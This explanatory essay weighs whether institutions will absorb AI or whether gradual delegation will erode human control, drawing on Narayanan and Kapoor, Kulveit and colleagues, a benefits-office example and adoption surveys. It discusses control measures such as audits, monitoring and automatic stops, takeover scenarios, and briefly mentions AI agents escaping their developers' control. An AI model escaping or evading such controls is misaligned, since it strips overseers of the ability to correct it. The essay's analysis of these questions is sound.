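# Will existing institutions absorb AI, or will gradual delegation erode human control?

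## What it means to hand decisions to AI

Delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting an AI system perform tasks or make decisions that people previously handled. Most instances are small, such as a firm letting software answer routine customer letters or a bank letting it sort loan applications. The dispute is about the combined effect of many such handovers. The absorption view holds that existing institutions and markets will adapt to AI, much as they adapted to electricity, and will keep it under human control without drastic measures. The erosion view holds that incremental delegation can lead to a lasting loss of human influence over economies, states and culture, even if no AI system misbehaves and every handover made sense to the people who agreed to it.

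In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, an opinion article in Time, Marshall (2026) wrote that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. Whether that is fair depends largely on what counts as a decision passing to a machine.

### AI agents

The systems at issue are mostly AI agents, which work towards a goal in steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent picks an action, carries it out with software (a database query, an email, a program it has just written), and uses the result to pick the next one, until it reaches the goal, fails, or needs something from a person. At the core of most agents is a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. The software around the model turns its text into actions. What an agent can do depends partly on the model and partly on the tools and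 permissions that people give it. For example, an agent that has permission to read a customer database but not to change it cannot delete records, however capable its model is.

At the firms that have gone furthest, agents now do a good deal of ordinary office work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Code written per person, sales per representative and the number of contracts processed all rose as employees took up the tools. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reported that 80% of delays in Claude sessions there come from agents waiting for a human. Anthropic is a poor guide to the average employer, though, because it sells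 agents and has rebuilt its own work around them. For its *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but less hiring, and who often got the most value where they had reorganised jobs around the AI. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reported on a survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Agent use had risen sharply within a year, but most organisations still limited what agents may do on their own.

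### A benefits office in four stages

At an office that decides claims for housing support, for example, an official checks a claimant's payslips, lease and bank statements against the rules, decides whether to pay and how much, and writes a letter giving reasons. The office can hand this work to an AI agent gradually.

At first, an official reads the file and decides the claim, and the AI only drafts the letter. The official can still do everything they could before, such as ask for a missing document, weigh an odd circumstance, or change the wording. Their only new duty is to catch mistakes in the draft. Anyone who asks who decided the claim can be given the official's name.

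At the next stage, the AI reads the file before the official does and recommends a decision, such as refusing a claim because of two unexplained deposits in March. The official must approve each decision before it takes effect, an arrangement usually called a human in the loop. The official can still withhold approval, open the original documents, or ring the claimant and learn that the deposits were a loan from her sister. But the official now starts from the AI's recommendation rather than the file, and will find anything the summary left out only by looking for it.

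At the next stage, the AI grants or refuses the claim and sends the letter. An official reviews some decisions afterwards, perhaps a random sample or only those that draw complaints. The official can reverse a wrong refusal and order back payment, but only after the refusal has taken effect, when the claimant may already have missed a month's rent. How well this review works depends heavily on details such as how many minutes the official has for each case and whether overturning a decision needs a supervisor's consent.

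Finally, the AI decides alone. No official looks at individual claims, and a claimant who objects must go to a court or some other body outside the office. Officials can oversee only the system as a whole. They can notice that refusals have doubled since spring, ask for a change in the AI's instructions, or press the office to switch the AI off.

Real offices need not take these steps in order or for every claim. An office could let the agent grant claims alone and send every refusal to a person, reasoning that a wrong refusal harms the claimant more than a wrong payment harms the treasury. Each step can also be sensible. A claimant who waits two days instead of six weeks is better off. The official's work changes rather than simply shrinking, from assessing claims to checking the agent's assessments. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, recalls the main idea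 of cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that dates from the early 1980s: new automation gives people a different kind of work, some of which nobody did before.

Statistics on AI use rarely separate the four stages. Anthropic publishes an index that sorts uses of Claude by whether people collaborate with the model or delegate to it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reported that 77% of companies' use followed automation patterns, often "full task delegation". This figure doesn't measure how often AI decides alone, because it comes from traffic between companies' software and Anthropic's models. A company that delegates a whole task may still have someone approve the result before acting on it, and that approval would not appear in the traffic.

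### Three things that people call control

Human control, in the broad sense relevant to this dispute, is people's practical ability to set goals, contest decisions, and change or withdraw the arrangements under which AI acts. People use "control" to mean at least three different abilities, and an office can lose one while keeping the others.

One power is approving individual decisions. An official in a benefits office keeps this power in full when the AI only drafts or recommends. When the AI decides and the official reviews, the official can only correct decisions afterwards, and when the AI decides alone, the official loses the power entirely. Approving every decision takes a lot of attention. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produce. Employees there now build tools that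 show them what the agents are doing, so they monitor the process instead of approving each item.

Another is setting the rules and goals. People have to set the income limit for housing support, decide whether a loan from a sister counts as income, and tell the agent whether to favour quick payment or avoiding overpayment when the documents conflict. In the example, a legislature would do part of this and the ministry another part. A contractor who turns the ministry's guidance into instructions for the agent would do more of it than their formal role implies. People can keep setting the rules even when every decision is automated. Automation may even make their rules more effective, since a legislature that raises the income limit could change every decision the next morning without retraining hundreds of clerks. But the people who set the rules must be able to find out how the system applies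 them.

The last is being able to take the task back. Besides a contract clause and an off switch, the office needs people who know how to assess a claim, records that those people can read, and the money to pay them. An office that has gone from forty assessors to three can switch the agent off, but claims will start to pile up within days, and within weeks the pressure to switch it on again will be hard to resist.

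An institution can have some of these abilities without the others, which affects how the evidence should be read. In one office, an official might sign every AI recommendation even though nobody could cope without the system. In another, the AI might decide alone under rules that the legislature watches closely, with trained staff in reserve. Anyone who measured control by counting signatures would rank the first office higher. That ranking may be right for a claimant with an unusual case, but it is probably wrong for a government that wants to change supplier or abandon the whole arrangement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes a similar distinction, proposing that the public see both how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people can oversee and intervene in what the agents do. A company could score well on oversight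 while coming to rely on AI for most of the research.

### Steering on purpose, and being needed

Officials, ministers and legislators steer deliberately when they use these powers, but the erosion view puts at least as much weight on something that nobody does deliberately. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known statement of that view, distinguishes two ways in which large institutions come to serve people.

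People exercise explicit control when they act to bring about an outcome they have in mind, for example by voting, striking, regulating, boycotting a company, or buying from one whose conduct they like.

Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. No one has to intend this. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas each wanted an income, and can pay for it because somebody wanted the customer's work. Similarly, a state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and employable, whatever its rulers think of them.

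Suppose a minister orders the benefits office to refuse claims on flimsy grounds. Carrying out the order takes hundreds of officials, and some will work slowly, resign, or pass the memo to a journalist. No statute gives them a veto, but they have a partial one because the work cannot go ahead without them. An AI agent that decides claims alone provides no such check unless somebody builds it in. Officials can also use this power badly, by stalling a generous reform or making things difficult for claimants they dislike.

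Kulveit and colleagues claim only that implicit alignment leaves people some influence over a system that relies on them, and that such a system eventually collapses if it fails to meet their basic needs. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee decent treatment, since states that depended entirely on human labour have seized property and committed genocide. They add that the importance of implicit alignment is hard to judge because nobody has ever seen a society without it, a difficulty that affects their own argument as much as anyone else's.

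### Where the two ideas come from

People worried about losing control to machines before computers existed. In June 1863, Samuel Butler wrote in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a half-joking letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that people were growing more subservient to machines "day by day". He expected them to live comfortably under machine rule, as horses and dogs live under human rule, because the machines would need people to feed and repair them. This is an early version of implicit alignment, in which a system serves people's interests because it depends on them. The letter calls for the destruction of every machine and adds that if this is impossible, the servitude has already begun. By this test, people have control only if they can take back the tasks they hand over.

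The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, returned to Butler's warning and explained how it could come true. Machines can act faster than people can understand what the machines are doing, so criticism may come too late to matter. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner had chosen a bad goal and did not know when to intervene.

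In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) used the name "whimpers" for catastrophes in which a posthuman civilisation drifts gradually but irrevocably away from everything people value. He had evolutionary competition in mind, not offices handing work to AI, but the idea that a permanent loss need not be sudden carried over to the debate about delegation.

The absorption view draws on the economic history of general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, which keep improving, and which prompt further inventions and new ways of working. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners rebuilt the factory floor around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), a report by OpenAI, which sells AI, places AI in a line of such technologies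 from steam engines to semiconductors.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener expected "an abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. A year earlier, in an article that the journalist John Markoff later described in The New York Times, he had warned of an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty" if factories combined the new machines with the value they then placed on human beings. But American factory employment did not peak until 1979. Kulveit and colleagues report that the share of US national income going to labour has stayed near 60% for over a century, but they argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, for example, but a person still had to know what to calculate. The record since 1950 is good evidence against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment.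 It is much weaker evidence about control, because employment and pay can hold steady while workers make fewer of the decisions.

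## Which claims the two views make, and where they conflict

The best-known statement of the absorption view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. Kulveit and colleagues had published their argument about gradual disempowerment three months earlier. The two works agree on more than their apparent opposition suggests, and *AI as Normal Technology* hardly discusses the claim that matters most to Kulveit and colleagues.

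### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", a category in which they include electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future, and prescribe how to treat it. They could be wrong about one of these and right about another. For instance, even if AI spread much faster than they predict, it might still be wise to treat it as a tool that people ought to control.

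Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between developing an AI capability and using it. A better model doesn't change how a benefits office works until the office has bought a product, tested it, rewritten its procedures and perhaps waited for a change in the law. They expect this process to take decades across the economy. In their view, benefits and harms arise only when someone deploys the technology, so firms, regulators and users get many chances to intervene.

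Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people who worry about superintelligence should instead worry about power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Many safety researchers assume that very capable AI will gain great power, so they try to make sure it will use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining dangerous power.

For this they rely mostly on ordinary engineering. They doubt that having a person approve every AI decision would work, because it gives up most of the benefit of automation. Either the person ends up approving decisions without really checking them, or the arrangement is "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They prefer audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic stops. At the benefits office, the agent might be able to pay housing support but not change a claimant's bank details. It might halt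 if refusals rose by a fifth in one day, and pass doubtful files to an official. Auditors could run last year's claims through a new version before the office adopted it.

As AI takes over more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does. Organisations will always be tempted to let AI run whole processes, but this makes the work harder to follow and mistakes harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these risks to act as "a natural check against ceding too much control". They rely mainly on market forces to keep AI under control, because they think poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to add to the pressure.

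Narayanan and Kapoor still see systemic risks, including rising inequality, mass job losses in particular occupations, concentration of power and democratic backsliding. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, that is, to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They use the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an open takeover, for example by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up as AI weakens economic and political structures and leaves society more vulnerable. Narayanan and Kapoor place their worries roughly under accumulative risk, but note that Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while they are concerned with "the current path of capitalism". Kulveit and colleagues also describe harm that accumulates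 without any attacker, so the two sides disagree less about how the damage would happen than about how severe it could be.

The essay excludes military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say involves classified capabilities and needs deeper analysis. This exclusion matters little for questions about offices and firms, but it leaves a large gap in any answer to the erosion view, because Kulveit and colleagues count the ability of soldiers and police to refuse orders among the main things that keep a government responsive to its people.

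Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarify in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis contains two arguments, one economic and one about safety, and that a reader can coherently accept either without the other. The economic argument is that better models will not by themselves remove the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of giving a system the right aims. The speed of adoption therefore does not by itself prove whether people are keeping or losing control.

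### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues build their case in six steps:

1. Economies, states and other large systems give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They do it partly through explicit control and partly through implicit alignment.
3. If they come to need less human labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results may drift away from what people want.
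4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another. A company can turn money into political influence, for example, and use that influence to make more money.
6. If several systems drift at once, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

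The last step covers two different outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but have less control. They might live well on dividends or a state income while most of the economy goes into computing projects that nobody chose and few understand. This could easily be mistaken for success, since growth would be high and public services might be excellent. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot secure even basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

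The argument depends on the third step, that people lose influence as institutions come to need them less. This is plausible but not obvious. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies take great care not to offend them, because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these governments still need the rest of the population.

Another reply is that the systems will keep each other in check. If companies stop paying wages, the state can tax them and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues respond that this moves the problem instead of solving it, because people would depend on the state for income while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. They also cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes, as evidence that one system can corrupt another just as easily as restrain it.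 But the example also supports the reply, since many governments did eventually tax and restrict smoking, though only after a very large number of deaths.

### Six claims to keep apart

Once the two positions are broken into separate claims, much of the apparent conflict disappears, and what remains is easier to see.

| Claim | Absorption view | Erosion view | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
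| AI will change the economy slowly | Yes, over decades | Takes no firm position; gradual progress is enough for the argument | No |
| A misaligned system could suddenly take over | Speculative; the main defences lie outside the AI model | Possible, but the argument does not need it | Hardly |
| People can control single deployments | Yes, with known methods | Each system may do as its users ask, but people may be unable to oversee AI work at full scale | Partly |
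| The economy will go on needing human labour | Yes, though jobs will change greatly | Perhaps not; AI could replace people in nearly all cognitive work | Yes |
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Not discussed in the account of risks | Yes; this is the centre of the argument | The absorption view gives no direct answer |
| People could reverse a loss of influence | Expects serious harm, but probably nothing existential; recommends making single AI actions reversible | Probably not, once it has gone far enough | Yes, on how bad things could get |

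Both sides think competition will push firms to abandon strict human approval as a way of controlling individual AI deployments. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to settle on audits and monitoring instead, because a firm that controls its AI badly suffers from the resulting mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues expect the competitive pressure to continue, so that firms that keep close oversight lose to firms that give it up.

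Which view is right depends partly on whom an error harms, and how soon. Market pressure is much better at correcting the benefits office's double payments than its wrongful refusals. A double payment shows up as a loss in the office's accounts. But if a claimant is wrongly refused and gives up, the office saves money and may never find out about the mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to the fear that a machine will follow orders so literally that it causes a disaster. They argue that a system would have to prove itself on less important decisions before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that a system without common sense would fail. This argument does little against the erosion view, which is mainly about systems that pass that test. Each year that the agent handles small claims well gives the office a reason to let it handle large ones.

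### Forty years or four

Two invented countries help to show which questions speed and reliability can settle. Suppose the first takes forty years to hand its work to AI. Wages start at 60% of national income and fall by 1.4 percentage points a year, too slowly for the decline to dominate any election. Ports, hospitals and tax offices switch to AI only after long trials. Every system does what its operators order, and accidents become rarer. By the end, wages make up 4% of national income, most people live comfortably on payments from the state, and a few computing companies provide nearly all the tax revenue.

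In the forty-first year, no AI system has disobeyed anyone, but a government that is behind in the polls postpones an election. Forty years earlier, the dockers would have gone on strike, the treasury would have lost revenue within weeks, and some police officers would have refused to clear the squares. Now the port runs without dockers, the treasury does not depend on taxing wages, and the police need few officers. People march, and the government waits for them to go home. Ministers have less freedom than they seem to, because they depend on the companies that fund the budget and run their departments' software.

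Suppose that another country makes most of the change in four years. AI drafts its contracts, sorts its benefit claims and plans its deliveries. People still do the work that AI does badly or that customers want a person to do, and many now specify and check what AI does. Wages stay at half of national income. Public offices keep trained staff and work without AI for one week every quarter. When refusals of housing support suddenly double, parliament withdraws the system within a month, and officials go back to deciding claims by hand until the contractor has found the fault. Those four years are hard on many workers, but the country can still reverse its decisions about AI.

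So people can lose control in a slow transition with reliable machines and keep it in a fast one. The largest difference between the countries is how completely AI replaced people, though they also differ in other ways, such as the trained staff in reserve. If people in the forty-year country still did a tenth of the work, including piloting ships, repairing the power grid and serving in the army, postponing the election would be dangerous again. With partial replacement, people may well lose some influence, and lose it unevenly, because ship pilots who strike may win concessions only for themselves. But the general and lasting loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear requires AI to replace people almost everywhere, including in the few jobs where a small group can bring a country to a halt.

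Narayanan and Kapoor deny that replacement will go that far, and this is the most direct conflict between the two views. They argue that when machines take over a task, its price tends to fall, and people move to tasks that machines do not yet do, including some that do not exist today. In their view, even if AI one day did everything that people do now, that would not make human labour superfluous.

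The forty-year story also assumes that a constitution and a long habit of voting do little to protect elections once citizens have nothing to withhold. A critic could dispute this, since judges might order the election to go ahead, and ministers might obey because they believe in elections. If institutions can keep working in this way, the erosion view fails even if AI does take nearly all the work. This would be a good argument for defenders of the absorption view to make, because it does not depend on any forecast about jobs.

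### A debate about superintelligence

Much of the public argument over *AI as Normal Technology* has not been about gradual delegation. Two weeks before the essay appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent, or far more capable than any person. The timing was a coincidence, but readers began treating the two as a pair. *Understanding AI as a social technology*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell, mentions that the journalist Ezra Klein used them to represent two outlooks.

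Alexander's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, appeared on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Alexander thought the disagreement depended on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and progress speeds up. They answered that the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the technology, so a better design cannot remove them. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

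The two sides also disagreed about the limits of human ability. Alexander argued that evolution on the African savanna never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there was no reason to think they were close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability has never depended on biology alone, because people extend it with tools, including AI. They felt that Alexander "mostly talks past us". That may be true, but a clearer exchange on these questions still would not have addressed whether institutions will keep serving people they no longer need.

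The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) narrows the dispute in the same way in *AI is not a normal technology*, writing that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can do everything a human can do, but better. The answer would settle a great deal about jobs, but not who governs, unless one also assumes that people without jobs cannot keep their votes and their courts.

In November 2025 both camps signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) arrives. The term means systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and that do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if such systems came into use within a decade, things would not be normal at all. AI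 would then be better than people at moving to new tasks when old ones disappeared.

This concession is important because Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to continue on the grounds that people can always move on to something else, and here they accept a condition under which moving on would not help. They think the condition is remote. In the same statement, they predict that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. They would therefore call the forty-year country unrealistic, but they have not overlooked it. They decline to discuss the very long run. They say their framework might still help along the way if strong AGI arrived gradually, but that nobody can reasonably plan for the endpoint. Their forecast therefore largely excludes a loss of influence that took three generations.

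All the signatories also oppose giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decision-making, because today's systems may be misaligned. The AI 2027 signatories add that it may make sense to hand over important decisions later, once developers have rigorously shown the systems to be safe. On the erosion view, that handover would itself be dangerous, because organisations would then have strong reasons to stop using people. The statement does not address this problem.

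### Changes of emphasis in 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as self-improving AI. Narayanan argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, although jobs would change radically. That argument is compatible with a decline in human work over several decades. Narayanan also warned the researchers that they would feed a political backlash if they let AI do much of their work without setting boundaries. Narayanan thus treats delegation as something people can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people who refuse will lose ground to those who don't.

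Kapoor and Narayanan returned to AI safety in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. In October, Narayanan appeared on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), where the starting question was whether AI is a kind of "alien mind" or something closer to earlier revolutionary technologies. The machines in the forty-year country, by contrast, are obedient and need not be alien.

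A November announcement comes closer to the erosion view's concerns. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which introduced a new research organisation called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that adapting to advanced AI "will require dramatic institutional change". In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had said that staying in control did not require drastic policy interventions. The two statements can be reconciled, since the interventions they chiefly had in mind in 2025 were restrictions meant to stop a superintelligence, but their emphasis has changed. Kapoor and colleagues now describe institutions as an important source of stability that needs "serious reforms", and they criticise people who treat existing professions and agencies as fixed. They also want resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm, recover and adapt, to become central to managing AI risks.

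Narayanan and Kapoor hold that institutions can adapt if people do the hard work of reforming them, so no one can now cite them to support the belief that existing institutions will cope as they are. On the erosion view, officials and companies may no longer have a reason to do that work on everyone's behalf once they depend on far fewer people.

### AI as a way of organising people

Some critics reject the picture of AI that much of this argument rests on. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, call it a category error to think of large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making. They class AI as a social technology, a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people, like the earlier examples of markets, bureaucracies and democracy. A language model connects its user with the people who wrote the texts it learned from, although the user has the illusion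 of dealing only with a machine.

*Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) introduces its interview by comparing these technologies to a "lossy JPG", a compressed image that keeps a picture's outline but loses some detail. A price similarly compresses everything that buyers and sellers know about a product. Long before it had computers, a benefits office compressed families' circumstances into entries on a form.

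Farrell and Shalizi dismiss predictions of an imminent Singularity, a moment when superintelligent AI transforms the human condition. In their view, the Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and AI is another stage of it. They share Narayanan and Kapoor's interest in history but are less willing to forecast, because they consider AI's consequences impossible to predict. They want social scientists and computer scientists to work together to study those consequences as they happen.

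Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI might concentrate power in a few people's hands, but they also think that a great deal of it could go to AI systems at the expense of people in general. Farrell and Shalizi's account challenges this second idea. If they are right, AI always connects people with other people, and it makes more sense to ask which of them gain. In the forty-year country, for instance, somebody owns the computing companies. This is a useful correction, but it offers limited comfort to a person the benefits agent has refused. The agent may connect her with the legislators who wrote the rules, the contractor who turned them into instructions, and thousands of strangers whose writing trained the model. She cannot ring the strangers to explain that the deposits were a loan from her sister, and they could not change the decision if she did.

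## How fast AI spreads, and what its speed settles

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because a new capability has to pass through four stages, each with its own speed limit. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, invention means new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. In early adoption, people and firms decide to use the products, and in adaptation, organisations, laws and habits change as use becomes widespread. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a talk based on the essay, uses programming as an example. The language model is the invention, a code editor with a model inside it is the innovation, and early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. In the adaptation stage, people might have software made for them personally.

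Each stage also needs its own kind of evidence. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, measure invention. To learn whether a product helps, researchers have to compare professionals working with and without it. Surveys measure adoption, and adaptation eventually appears in economic statistics. A record benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a benefits office will soon change how it works.

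### From a new model to a changed office

Narayanan and Kapoor say herding slows the invention stage. Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI. In 2026 this looks like the weakest of the limits. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold however fast methods improved, because the later stages would still be slow.

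Innovation is slower because a system that can do a task may not do it reliably. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which driving produced data that improved the software, which in turn allowed more driving. This took over two decades because a car that is still learning can kill someone.

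Testing a product before release does not always reveal its flaws. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a signal that cannot help doctors who do not yet suspect the condition.

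Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, what an organisation's staff know but have never written down. An experienced assessor at the benefits office may know that a large local employer pays its staff every four weeks, so one month a year has two payslips. A developer might discover this only by running the agent there and seeing which of its decisions officials correct. The office in the next town has different local quirks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this learning by doing to happen sector by sector, and sometimes organisation by organisation, partly because organisations dislike sharing sensitive data.

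Once a product works, people still have to change their habits. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after their release. The guide also discusses an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, including for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. But the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

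Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm, partly because of safety regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to decide, for example, whether a defendant is dangerous or a child is at risk. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used the methods behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly take this as evidence of how far use lags behind invention. But it also weakens the case that slow adoption protects human control, because these institutions let formulas shape decisions about liberty and family life without waiting for good AI.

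Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many organisations to change together. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious to everyone involved.

### Why electricity took forty years

The usual historical example of slow adaptation comes from the economic historian Paul David. In 1990, economists were trying to explain why computers had done so little for productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work. David compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current, and argued that electricity had raised productivity only after a similarly long delay.

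Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to an article on History News Network. Electricity then spread slowly. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats David's figures for about 1900, when 3% of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Nearly 40 years passed between Thomas Edison's first central power station and visible gains in productivity.

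The main obstacle was the design of factories. A steam-powered factory had one engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners stacked several floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Many of the first owners to electrify simply replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. This produced almost no measurable gain, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. The gains came when owners gave every machine its own small motor. They could then remove the overhead shafts, move into lighter single-storey buildings, and arrange the machines in the order the work required. But an owner whose old factory was still sound had little reason to build a new one. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) places the turning point after 1914–17 and credits looser regulation, which let manufacturers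 experiment.

David later defended the comparison against sceptics who thought that electrification and computerisation had little in common. Extending it to AI is riskier, since an office can change its software without moving to a new building. Still, the early mistake seems easy to repeat. A benefits office that has an AI agent fill in the old forms, in the old order, for the same three signatures is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor. The office would gain more by redesigning the whole claims process. It would also settle during the redesign which decisions officials will keep, so this slow last stage may be the most important one for human control.

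Narayanan and Kapoor note that factory workers had more autonomy after factories were reorganised around electric motors than before. So a long technological transition can leave workers with more say over their work. It is less clear that this precedent fits AI, because electric motors replaced steam engines, whereas AI agents may replace an official's judgement.

### Two years of survey figures

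In August 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. They found that 39.4% used generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request. That figure made headlines, but Narayanan and Kapoor drew attention to another one from the same survey. Most people used the technology rarely, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Bick and colleagues combined this with the median result of five randomised studies, in which AI raised productivity on a task by 25%. The gain for the whole economy would then be:

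- at the low end, 0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125%
- at the high end, 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%

They warned that results from small studies might not hold across the economy. In a 2025 revision, which added a survey from November 2024, Bick and colleagues tried another method, asking users how much longer their work that week would have taken without AI. Users reported savings averaging 5.4% of their hours. Since about a quarter of workers were users, this came to 1.4% of all work hours, which a standard economic model converts into a possible productivity gain of 1.1%. That is above the range Narayanan and Kapoor quoted.

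Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* continues the same series of surveys.

| United States | August 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 39.4% | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for work | 28.0% | 40.5% |
| Work hours spent using it | 0.5–3.5% | 5.3% |
| Productivity gain, at 25% per assisted hour | 0.125–0.875% | about 1.3% |
| Work hours saved, by users' own estimate | 1.4% (August and November) | 2.1% |

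The 1.3% comes from repeating the 2024 arithmetic with the new share of hours. The calculation still uses the 25% from the early studies, which may be too low for today's systems.

AI use at work has not risen steadily. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported the tracker's figures for May 2026: 45.2% of workers used AI, and AI was used for 6.3% of all work hours. Both figures were lower by August, but surveys of this size are noisy, so a single dip may not reflect a real decline.

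In 2024, workplace use of generative AI was about level with that of personal computers at a similar stage. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, 27% of workers used generative AI, and 25% used computers in 1984, three years after the IBM PC. According to the tracker, generative AI has now reached a level of workplace use that computers took three times as long to reach. This makes it harder to maintain what Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in their 2025 essay, that by some measures generative AI might have spread much more slowly than the personal computer. They can still object that a chatbot costs little or nothing, whereas an early computer was expensive, and that counting users doesn't measure how much they use it.

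Hours of use measure intensity better, but they measure delegation poorly because they count only the time people spend with AI. An agent that decides a thousand claims overnight without supervision adds nothing to the total. If offices moved from using AI for assistance to delegating fully, the share of hours spent with AI could fall while AI made more of the decisions.

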